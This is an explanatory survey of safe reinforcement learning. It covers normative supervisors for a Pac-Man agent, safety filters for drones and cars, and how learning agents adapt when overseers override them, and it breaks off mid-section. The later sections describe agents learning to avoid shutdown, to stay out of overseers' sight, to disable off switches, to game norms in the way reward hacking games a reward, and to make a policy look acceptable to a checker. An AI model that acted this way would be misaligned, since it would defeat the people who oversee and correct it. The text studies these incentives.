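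On an ordinary trip, $r_1$ supports the ban and nothing opposes it, so the corridor is forbidden. If the delivery is urgent, $r_2$ opposes the ban and no applicable rule outranks it, so the prover cannot derive the ban and the robot may go through. If there is also an operation, $r_3$ applies and outranks $r_2$, which restores the ban. If the robot ends up in the corridor anyway, it violates the ban, and $r_4$ still requires it to go slowly.

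To require the short cut for urgent deliveries instead of merely permitting it, the hospital would replace $r_2$ with a defeasible rule, $\text{urgent} \Rightarrow_O \text{corridor}$, and rank it above $r_1$. Without the ranking, the two rules would block each other, and the prover would derive neither duty.

This logic is weaker than many others, but its provers are fast. Their running time grows only linearly with the size of the theory, so a program can run one before every action.

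### One decision by the normative supervisor

The normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built in 2021 enforces norms with exceptions and conflicts on an agent that plays Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating one earns 200 points, but the "vegan" rule forbids it.

At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. It translates them into facts. Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2,3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2,5). A step north leads to (2,4), which the ghost could also enter. The supervisor treats any move that could end in eating a ghost as eating it, so it adds the fact that the ghost is in range to the north, along with this rule:

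$$\text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\text{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{North}.$$

The prover derives that Pac-Man must not go north, and the supervisor deletes that move before the policy chooses.

If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each move in turn, it assumes that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and counts the rules that apply and the rules that this assumption defeats:

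$$\text{score} = \#\text{applied} - \#\text{defeated}.$$

The supervisor passes the moves with the highest score to the policy, which breaks any tie. It also saves a report of the positions and available moves so that people can later find out why the violation happened.

One such report describes a scared ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and standing still all broke the vegan rule. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. Moving now broke two rules and standing still broke one, so the supervisor offered only "stop".

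Counting broken rules is a crude way to compare wrongs, because breaking a trivial rule counts as much as breaking a serious one. If a hospital splits one rule into two, breaking it counts twice. In 2024, Neufeld suggested weighting violations as a possible extension.

The supervisor needs only a description of the current state, not a model of how the world changes, so an owner can edit the rules while the agent is running. But someone has to write those rules and connect them to what the agent can observe. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often have to do this by hand, and that finding all the exceptions, and the exceptions to exceptions, can be even harder.

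In the vegan tests, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds. These tests ran on a laptop, with theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules. When no move complied, scoring the alternatives took 45.6 milliseconds on average. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for agents that must react very quickly or handle large amounts of data.

### A later correction

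Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, found that the original design causes trouble when an agent can fulfil a duty in more than one way. The supervisor removed a move only if the prover derived a ban on that specific move.

Neufeld's example is a game in which a merchant carries wood and ore to market past bandits. If the bandits attack, the merchant must negotiate, and unloading the goods counts as negotiating. If singing also counted, and the program turned the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing, it would create a conflict that the original norms do not contain, because the merchant can do only one thing at a time.

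The corrected version first assumes that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and then collects the duties that remain unfulfilled:

$$\text{viol}(s,a) = \{\neg l : \text{the prover derives } O(l) \text{ but not } l\}.$$

Unloading and singing both count as negotiating, so either one fulfils the merchant's duty to negotiate, while fighting does not. The supervisor offers the actions with the fewest violations. If any actions comply fully, it offers only those.

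Neufeld also computed these counts in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions, which took 484 milliseconds for the merchant game. The agent can then look up the answer in a table without running a prover. Each additional fact that the rules mention can double the table's size, and the owner must recompute it after changing a rule. The logic still cannot handle duties that involve time, such as deadlines.

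### How well Pac-Man kept the rules

The main experiments used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that moved at random. Pac-Man gained 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per move. Neufeld and colleagues trained each agent by Q-learning on 250 games and then tested it on 1,000. The "hungry" agent in the table had learned to hunt scared ghosts, so its policy conflicted with the rules.

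| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
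| Vegan until the first violation | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, then vegetarian | 90.6% | 1,215.8 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

Under the vegan rule, the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games fell from about 1,740 to 43, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. Its score fell, because eating ghosts had been worth up to 800 points per game. A second agent had learned to avoid all ghosts, scared or not. It won 90.5% of its games without the supervisor and 91.4% with it, so the supervisor did not lower the win rate of a policy that already mostly complied.

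Under the vegetarian rule, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and went on eating orange ones. The only change was the deletion of one rule.

Neufeld's first 2022 experiment tested an explicit exception in a similar maze. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and constitutive norms stated that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. An ordinary Q-learning agent under supervision ate an average of 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent that learned the norms through penalties avoided both ghosts despite the permission, because its description of the maze did not distinguish their colours. With a better description it learned the exception, but it still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.

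These conditions are favourable for a supervisor because Pac-Man has at most five moves to choose from, the program has exact data on every position, and the norms concern a single kind of act. The tests show that the method can apply an exception correctly, but they contain few of the conflicts between norms that the logic is meant to handle.

### Was the supervisor present during training?

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues described the agent as already trained, and Neufeld did the same in 2024. The longer 2022 article with the 1,000-game tests does not state outright whether the supervisor was active during training. However, it describes the agent's behaviour as "pre-learned" and suggests including the norms in training as future work, which both suggest that the agent trained without the supervisor.

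The "vegan until the first violation" test produced a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Pac-Man was not allowed to eat ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat others for the rest of the game. It violated the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain vegan rule, it had eaten only 43 ghosts, all of them violations.

The agent ate more ghosts because the permission let it follow its hungry policy and hunt them again. Neufeld and colleagues argue that violations rose because a first violation now made further rewards available, and these rewards taught the agent to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

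This explanation works only if the agent was still learning while the permission was in force, either in training or during the test games. A frozen policy would face the same restrictions under both sets of rules until its first violation, so it should break the vegan rule in about the same number of games under each.

The rise might also be due to chance, since two counts of this size would typically differ by about 10 through random variation alone, and these differ by 12. A variant that permitted eating more ghosts only if they were the colour already eaten gave a similar figure, with 57 violations and 68 ghosts. This slightly strengthens the evidence that the rise is real, but doesn't settle it.

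The mechanism is plausible for any agent that keeps learning. Alcaraz calls it "norm avoidance" when agents game their norms, and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. If urgent deliveries may use the corridor, a robot that can influence which deliveries count as urgent has a reason to make more of them urgent. Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding any reward that results from a violation, but the supervisor would then be changing the rewards the agent learns from as well as acting on the agent's moves.

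### Walking into a trap one permitted step at a time

The supervisor checks only the next move, so, unlike a shield, it can let an agent reach a position where every move breaks a rule. Governatori and Rotolo proved in 2008 that an agent can sometimes comply only by avoiding a situation, even if that means giving up its goal.

Nearly all the vegan violations in the violation reports occurred when Pac-Man stood in a corner or a tunnel with a scared ghost on each side. The only other kind occurred once in two thousand games, when Pac-Man was in a dead end with a ghost at its exit. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no other position forces a vegan Pac-Man to break the rule, since two ghosts cannot block three exits.

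Neufeld and colleagues respond by adding rules against entering dangerous positions. In an early test of 100 games, a vegetarian Pac-Man with little training ate one blue ghost. From the logs, they identified two hazards, the dead end and a situation in which Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment. In the second case, the ghost is not yet blue when Pac-Man chooses its move, so the rule does not apply, but it is blue by the time they collide. They banned Pac-Man from approaching these spots when a ghost was near, and it ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games.

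That is weak evidence that the remedy works, since the difference is one ghost. In the 1,000-game tests, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the added rules, probably because it had less reason to visit the dead end.

The "cautious" rules apply the same remedy to the vegan game. They ban Pac-Man from the power pellets, so the ghosts never become scared and Pac-Man cannot eat them. This eliminated violations, but Pac-Man won only 13.9% of its games. Every game was still winnable in principle, because clearing the maze does not require the power pellets. However, ghosts could trap Pac-Man against a forbidden cell, and the supervisor blocked it from entering that cell even when the alternative was death. Pac-Man also got stuck when its policy kept ranking a forbidden move first and "stop" second. The "over-cautious" rules ban whole regions of 3 by 4 cells around the pellets.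 Those regions also contain food that Pac-Man needs to win, so it lost every game.

Adding rules therefore works when somebody can identify the traps and write narrow rules to keep the agent out of them. Neufeld and colleagues concede that this will not always be possible and that a way to plan ahead would be desirable.

Neufeld later illustrated the problem with a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, so the car has to turn round and find another way. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally, although a different turn earlier would have avoided both.

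Minimising violations overall may require a deliberate violation now. In one version of the merchant game, the merchant can either enter a forbidden area or go around it and later have to cross two others. A supervisor that filters each step always sends the merchant around, which leads to one more violation in total. An agent that Neufeld trained with penalties for violations entered the first area. An owner might welcome this trade-off for parking rules and reject it for rules that protect patients, but neither method distinguishes between the two kinds of rule.

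Neufeld recommends combining supervision with training on the norms. The tests used a maze of only 5 by 3 cells, and the supervisor was on only during test games. Under supervision, an agent that had never learned the norms stopped eating ghosts entirely, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. An agent trained with penalties and left unsupervised won 82.0% of its games and ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With both training and supervision, it won 86.3% and ate one ghost.

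## What does an agent lose if it never learned about the constraint?

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and nothing on the way, with a discount factor of 0.9. The shortest route leads through a door and takes two steps, so heading for the door is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Waiting one step and then using the door is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. A detour takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so the trained robot goes straight through the door.

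Now the owner freezes the policy and bans the door. A supervisor deletes "door" from the list of options, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest learned value, which is to wait. One step later it is in the same place with the same options, so it waits again and never reaches the goal. The value of 8.1 is correct only if the robot can use the door at the next step. That was true during training, but the value is never updated because the policy is frozen.

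An agent that relearns under the ban learns that its best option after waiting is the detour. Waiting is then worth $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$, so setting off at once is better. With a learning rate of 0.5, Q-learning lowers the estimate for waiting from 8.1 to 7.70, then 7.31, then 6.94, and the robot takes the detour after three waits. This works only if the update excludes the banned door from its maximum. If the door's old value of 9 stays in, the target for waiting remains 8.1 and the robot keeps waiting even though it is learning.

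The robot's loss has two parts. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return without the ban, $V^*_\phi$ the best possible return with the filter $\phi$ in place, and $V^\pi_\phi$ the return of the frozen policy $\pi$ behind that filter. Then

$$V^* - V^\pi_\phi = (V^* - V^*_\phi) + (V^*_\phi - V^\pi_\phi).$$

For the robot, this is $9 - 0 = 1.71 + 7.29$. Even a perfectly adapted agent would lose 1.71 under the rule, and the robot loses the other 7.29 because it never learned about the rule.

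The second part depends heavily on the details. If the robot had no option to wait, it would take the detour straight away and lose only the 1.71. If its policy were random and chose the detour with probability 0.2 at each step, it would leave after five steps on average, and its expected return would be 5.21. In Neufeld's small maze, Pac-Man won many fewer games under supervision. The rules alone cannot account for that drop, since an agent trained on the norms won far more games under the same supervision.

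### Chattering

With continuous actions, an unadapted policy is more likely to chatter than to stand still, as the car did when it braked, held its speed and braked again on its way to the wall. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that chattering worsens performance and can undermine the safety guarantee.

A predictive filter relies on a model of the machine and a bound on that model's error. Engineers estimate both from test runs. If those runs didn't include such rapid switching, the estimates may not hold when it occurs.

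Part of the cause lies in the filter. A standard predictive filter minimises only the correction to the next action and ignores how much correction the later steps will need. It can therefore let a machine come very close to the boundary and then correct it sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add up the corrections over the next $M$ steps instead:

$$\min_{u_0, u_1, \dots}\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\, \big\| \pi(x_j) - u_j \big\|^2,$$

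where $u_j$ is the planned action, $x_j$ the predicted state, and $w(j)$ a weight. The safety constraints stay the same, and $M = 1$ gives the standard filter. A larger $M$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. On a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, raising $M$ from 1 to 10 reduced the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

The controller did not need retraining, but the filter has to run the policy on the model to predict what the policy will propose in states the drone has not reached yet. The owner can keep the policy closed but must be able to query it at will.

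A longer horizon also wouldn't help the robot at the banned door, because this filter minimises departures from the policy's proposals and has no information about the goal. The look-ahead that Jin and colleagues attach to a finished value table could help, since it recalculates the values with the shield in place.

### Adding the filter late or training with it

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three ways to combine a learning agent with a filter. Engineers can train the agent normally and filter its actions only at run time, or they can filter its actions during training. The third way, filter-aware learning, adds a signal such as a penalty for each correction, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

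*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared these options on drones. In the simulation, a drone had to follow a figure of eight for 250 time steps and earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that tracked it perfectly would break them.

All the controllers used the same standard learning algorithm. One group trained without a filter and was penalised by $\beta$ for every step outside the limits. With $\beta = 0$, the controller got no information about the limits. The other group trained behind the filter and was penalised by $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction. Its training episodes also began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

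The controller with no information about the limits scored 222.1 without a filter and 200.2 with one. The best controller trained behind the filter, with $\alpha = 1$, scored 214.1. By that measure, about 8 of the 22 lost points came from the limits themselves and about 14 from not having learned about them. The split is rough, because the best controller flown without a filter reached 229.0.

The unaware controller also chattered more. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how fast the rotor commands change. The figure was 16.4 for the unaware controller and 7.5 for the one trained with the filter, which fell to 3.8 when they raised $\alpha$ to 10. Every test used a filter with a two-step lookahead, which already reduced chattering for all the controllers.

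They then used a more detailed simulation to train controllers for a real Crazyflie, and flew each controller five times around a figure of eight. The filter was on in every flight, and the highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return in flight | Rate of change of commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violations penalised ($\beta = 1$) | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
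| Filter, corrections penalised ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, corrections penalised ($\alpha = 1$) | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, corrections penalised ($\alpha = 10$) | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The best controller trained behind the filter scored 52.6 points, or 20%, more than the unaware one. The penalised controller in the second row had never flown with the filter before its test flights, yet it gained 48.2 of those points and flew more smoothly than any controller trained behind the filter. On this task, then, the unaware controller did worse mainly because it had never learned the rule, and having the filter in training added little to the return. The remaining 4.4 points are weak evidence for training with the filter, since the penalised controller's score varied by about that much between flights.

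A likely explanation is that a controller trained to avoid violations keeps away from the limits. The filter then seldom intervenes, so the controller's lack of experience with it hardly matters.

The simulation results were similar. With $\beta = 0.1$, a controller trained without the filter achieved a return of 210.3 when run with it, and its commands changed at a rate of only 4.7. But the penalty needed tuning, since at $\beta = 1$ the return was 199.1, no better than without a penalty.

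The filter made a bigger difference to the training itself. In the simulation, controllers trained without it spent between 67% and 83% of their training steps outside the limits, compared with about 0.2% for those trained with it. The latter figure was not zero because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan. This difference matters a great deal if the agent is trained on a real machine. Controllers with filtered actions and safe starting states also needed 2.5 times fewer interactions than the standard method to pass a return of 200, although each training step took about five times as long to compute.

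In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) also varied the penalty and the filter separately, for a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. An agent trained with neither succeeded in 51.4% of 1,000 test environments. Penalising the proposed actions that a filter would have corrected, without correcting them, raised this to 91.9%. Agents trained and tested with the filter succeeded in 98.8% without the penalty and 99.0% with it. Here too, the penalty alone brought most of the improvement. The filter's further gain of about seven percentage points may partly reflect collisions it prevented during the test, because the penalty-only agent was tested without a filter. The comparison did not include an agent that had a filter only at run time.

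An owner who buys a finished policy can use neither remedy, since adding a penalty also means retraining. The drone results suggest that a robot may lose little when the owner adds a filter if it has already learned to respect a similar limit, so the owner could ask the manufacturer whether it has.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Training behind a filter could itself hurt an agent's performance if the filter kept the agent from discovering good behaviour. The theorem by Oh and colleagues rules out any lasting loss of this kind if the filter is perfect.

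Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$ from state $s$. A filter $\phi$ is perfect if, for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The first condition makes every executed action safe. The second requires the filter to leave an action unchanged if it is already safe. When the filter rejects a proposed action, it may substitute any safe action.

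The agent learns in the filtered environment, and the algorithm records the proposed action, not the executed one. Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. They then prove three claims:

1. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever policy it tries.
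2. A learning algorithm that converges on every ordinary MDP of this kind also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter in the real one comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The first claim follows from the usual safe-set argument. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an MDP, so existing convergence proofs apply, such as those for tabular Q-learning under the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration.

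The proof of the third claim compares two ways of choosing the best action when later states have values $V$:

$$\max_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, while on the right, an agent without a filter may choose only safe actions. The first condition ensures that $\phi(s,a)$ is always safe, and the second ensures that every safe action is $\phi(s,a)$ for some $a$. The two sides are therefore equal for any $V$. Since the discount factor is below 1, repeating this calculation leads to the same unique optimal values in both cases. A policy's return in the filtered environment is, by construction, the return of the executed actions in the real one, which completes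 the proof.

Suppose a filter turns every attempt to use the banned door into a wait. In the filtered environment, "door" and "wait" are both worth 6.56 and the detour is worth 7.29. An agent that learns there takes the detour, which is the best any agent can do under the ban. The ban still lowers the agent's return, but the agent no longer loses anything more from not having learned about it.

This is the "complete separation" that Oh and colleagues describe. It requires no penalty for corrections, but the agent has to train behind the filter and run behind the same filter afterwards. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a filter that an owner adds to a finished policy. The frozen robot earns 0 in a filtered environment where 7.29 is possible, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the robot never learned in that environment. Tightening the rule later causes the same problem even for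 an agent that trained behind a filter, because the agent adapted to the old filter.

The second condition matters too, because if the filter also blocked the detour, the robot would be just as safe but would never reach its goal, however long it trained. Real filters usually block some safe actions, and training cannot make up for what the agent loses as a result.

### Why learning behind a filter can be slow

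The theorem describes the end result of learning but doesn't estimate how long learning takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse one effect that can slow learning, which they call action aliasing. A filter that picks the closest safe action maps many proposals to the same executed action, so those proposals all earn the same reward.

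In the earlier example, the car had to brake at 0.91 m/s² or more to stay in the safe set. The filter applies 0.91 m/s² whether the policy proposes no braking or 0.9 m/s². Because the outcome is the same, the agent gets no sign that 0.9 was nearly right.

A penalty on the size of the correction supplies this missing signal. With the squared penalty from the drone experiments and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is about 0.83 for proposing no braking and 0.0001 for proposing 0.9. In theory, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, since an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly, but it can make the agent too cautious in practice. The simulated drone's return fell from 214.1 to 202.4 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 100.

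Agents sometimes adapt without such a penalty. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a planner for a simulated drifting car with a filter in place throughout. The filter made large corrections in early episodes and few in late ones. The reward had no term for corrections, but it penalised straying from the path, which the filter also guarded against.

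### Tests on simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward the faster it drove along a circle, again without crossing a wall.

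Nobody can compute a perfect filter for these tasks, because the car's observations have 72 and 40 dimensions. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates which states are safe, and built two filters from them. One uses the network's estimate directly. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the car can stop safely.

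They trained agents behind each filter and compared them with two unfiltered agents. One unfiltered agent learned under a budget for violations, and the other's episodes ended at the first violation. They repeated each run with five random seeds. The agents behind the simulating filter committed no violations in either task. Those behind the simpler filter committed some, but fewer than the unfiltered agents.

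The filtered agents matched the final returns of the best unfiltered agent in the Goal task. In the Circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster than all the others and ended with a higher return. The theorem predicts only that a filtered agent can match the best safe policy. The extra return probably reflects better exploration, since the unfiltered agents spent part of their training running into the wall.

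These tests support the claim that an agent loses little by training with a good filter in place. They cannot show how much an agent loses when the filter is added only after training, because no agent was tested that way.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *FAITH*. Their method learns a filter from experience, without a model of the machine, and trains the task policy with that filter in place. In a Circle task with a car, the policy trained this way earned an average return of 19.20. When the researchers applied the filter only after training the policy, the average return fell to 8.96, and results varied widely across the three training runs.

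In a simpler task, a point moving along a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre while the reward drew it towards a target outside that range. The best possible safe controller scored −219.37, the policy trained behind the filter −220.64, and the policy trained without it −230.45. The policy trained with the filter was therefore about 1 point below the best safe controller, and the other was about 11 points below. The loss from training without the filter was much smaller than in the Circle task, perhaps because the reward pulls the point straight towards the boundary, so even a badly adapted policy ends up close to the best safe position.

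Some of this loss may come from the filter, which in these experiments learns from the policy's experience. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a policy that proposes more unsafe actions makes a good filter harder to learn. The share of safe episodes in the Circle task also fell slightly, from 100% to 98.4%.

In another test, they kept a finished filter fixed and trained a new policy behind it from scratch. The new policy scored 18.46 in the Circle task, close to the original pair's score, and committed no violations. An existing filter can therefore be reused with a new policy without modification, if the policy trains behind it.

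### Learning to cooperate with a filter

In the drone experiments, a controller that had learned the rule lost almost nothing when the filter was first applied. That did not hold for robots facing an opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, in which two robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The game also has an asymmetric version with one attacker and one defender.

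The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies behind this filter, without giving them information about it or penalising corrections. They say the policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by using tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions.

They compared the result with policies from four other training methods that all took the safety rules into account. They tested each of these policies without a filter and with the same filter added afterwards. The table gives the share of games won against the whole pool of opponents.

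| Training method | Symmetric game: no filter / filter | Attack and defence: no filter / filter |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | – / 76.5% | – / 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 68.1% / 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% / 53.5% | 51.4% / 41.6% |
| Budget for violations | 37.6% / 40.5% | 22.3% / 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 37.2% / 44.6% | 63.0% / 49.5% |

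In the symmetric game, the added filter made all four kinds of policy safer. For the policies with an adaptive penalty, the share of games without a violation rose from 69.1% to 91.5%. Since a violation loses the game, this should have produced more wins, but the win rates hardly changed. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four win rates fell, one of them by 22 percentage points. The filter must therefore have made these policies lose games they would otherwise have won. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and that the frequent corrections made them play worse.

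All four methods had taught the policies the rule, so ignorance of it cannot be the whole explanation. The filter probably enforced more than the rule. It assumed the opponent would make the worst possible move, so it could intervene in situations where an ordinary opponent posed no danger. A policy penalised only for actual falls and collisions does not learn from that penalty where such a filter will intervene. The drone had no opponent, and its filter had to allow only for small errors in the model.

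Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better with any other safe strategy in the original game. The result doesn't cover opponents that might break the rules, although the tests included some unfiltered opponents.

A hospital robot may face the same difficulty as the robots on the field. Even if it learned to avoid collisions, it could move slowly under a filter that allows for any passer-by stepping in front of it. The hospital could have the robot trained with that filter on, or choose a filter that guards against fewer of the movements people might make and accept a weaker guarantee.

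## How does an agent that keeps learning respond to being overridden?

A safety filter changes the effects of an agent's actions. Before the hospital installed one, the robot entered the corridor when it proposed to. Now the same proposal sends it along the detour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. If training continues with the filter in place, the policy may learn to account for the filter, depending on the learning algorithm.

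In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a case where adapting to interruptions is unwelcome. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Suppose for simplicity that the robot chooses between the two tasks once a day. The average reward for going outside is then 0.5, so a robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

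### Separating the chosen action from the executed one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. In the ordinary model, the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent carries out $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. A mask is one simple case.

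The function takes the whole policy as an input, so an override in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in another. The model can therefore represent a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation, or inspects a neural network's internals, before letting the agent proceed. It also covers worn motors and other damage that makes a machine act differently from what its policy specifies.

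Several learning objectives lead to the same best policy when an agent is never overridden, so programmers can pick whichever is easiest to compute. Overrides can make these objectives lead to different policies.

### What each objective makes of an override

The most direct objective is to find the policy with the highest average return. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies, recording the total reward of each, and moving towards the ones that scored well. These totals include every effect of the overrides, so the method adapts to them. In the warehouse, policies that go outside earn 0.5 on average and policies that sort earn 0.6, so the search settles on sorting.

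Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The equation does not contain $P_A$. Its maximum runs over all actions, including those an overseer would block, so the solution is the same as in a world without overrides. The best action outside, carrying a box, is worth 1. With $\gamma = 1$, going outside is therefore also worth 1, and the robot goes out however often somebody shuts it down there.

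Sarsa is a related algorithm, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that each update uses. It replaces the maximum with one particular next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Normally $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. When actions can be overridden, the programmer has to choose whether $a'$ is the action the policy picks or the one the agent carries out. Langlois and Everitt call the first version virtual Sarsa and the second empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa uses "carry" every day and values going outside at 1, like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses "carry" on dry days and "shut down" on wet ones, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays inside.

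An earlier hypothesis attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose, while Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it is following. But both versions of Sarsa are on-policy and they respond in opposite ways, so this distinction cannot explain the difference.

Empirical Sarsa is also inconsistent, because it accounts for overrides from the next step onwards but picks the current action as if nobody could override it. Sometimes it has no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the override happens only if the policy picks one particular action with probability 1. That action has the highest value as long as its probability is below 1. At probability 1, the override makes it worse than the alternative, so no policy always picks the action that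 has the highest value under that policy.

### Two incentives to avoid overrides

A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that lead the agent towards states where overrides restrict it less. The warehouse robot that stays indoors follows this incentive, and so would a hospital robot that chose routes out of the staff's sight or disabled its own off switch.

Under an adversarial policy incentive, the algorithm favours policies that avoid triggering the override at the current step, either by choosing different actions or by making the policy look acceptable to whoever checks it. Despite the name, the result can be harmless. For example, a drone may respond to this incentive by learning to propose only permitted commands, so that its filter never has to correct it.

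Langlois and Everitt work out from causal diagrams which objective has which incentive.

| What the algorithm optimises | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Values using the policy's next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Values using the executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

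### Experiments with a supervisor, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

To distinguish the four algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a small game with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and in 10% of games it gets the other. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more point in either place. A supervisor oversees only the real task. It checks what the policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

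Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted ten million steps each. The averages below follow from the rules of the game. The last row describes an honest policy, which none of the algorithms learned.

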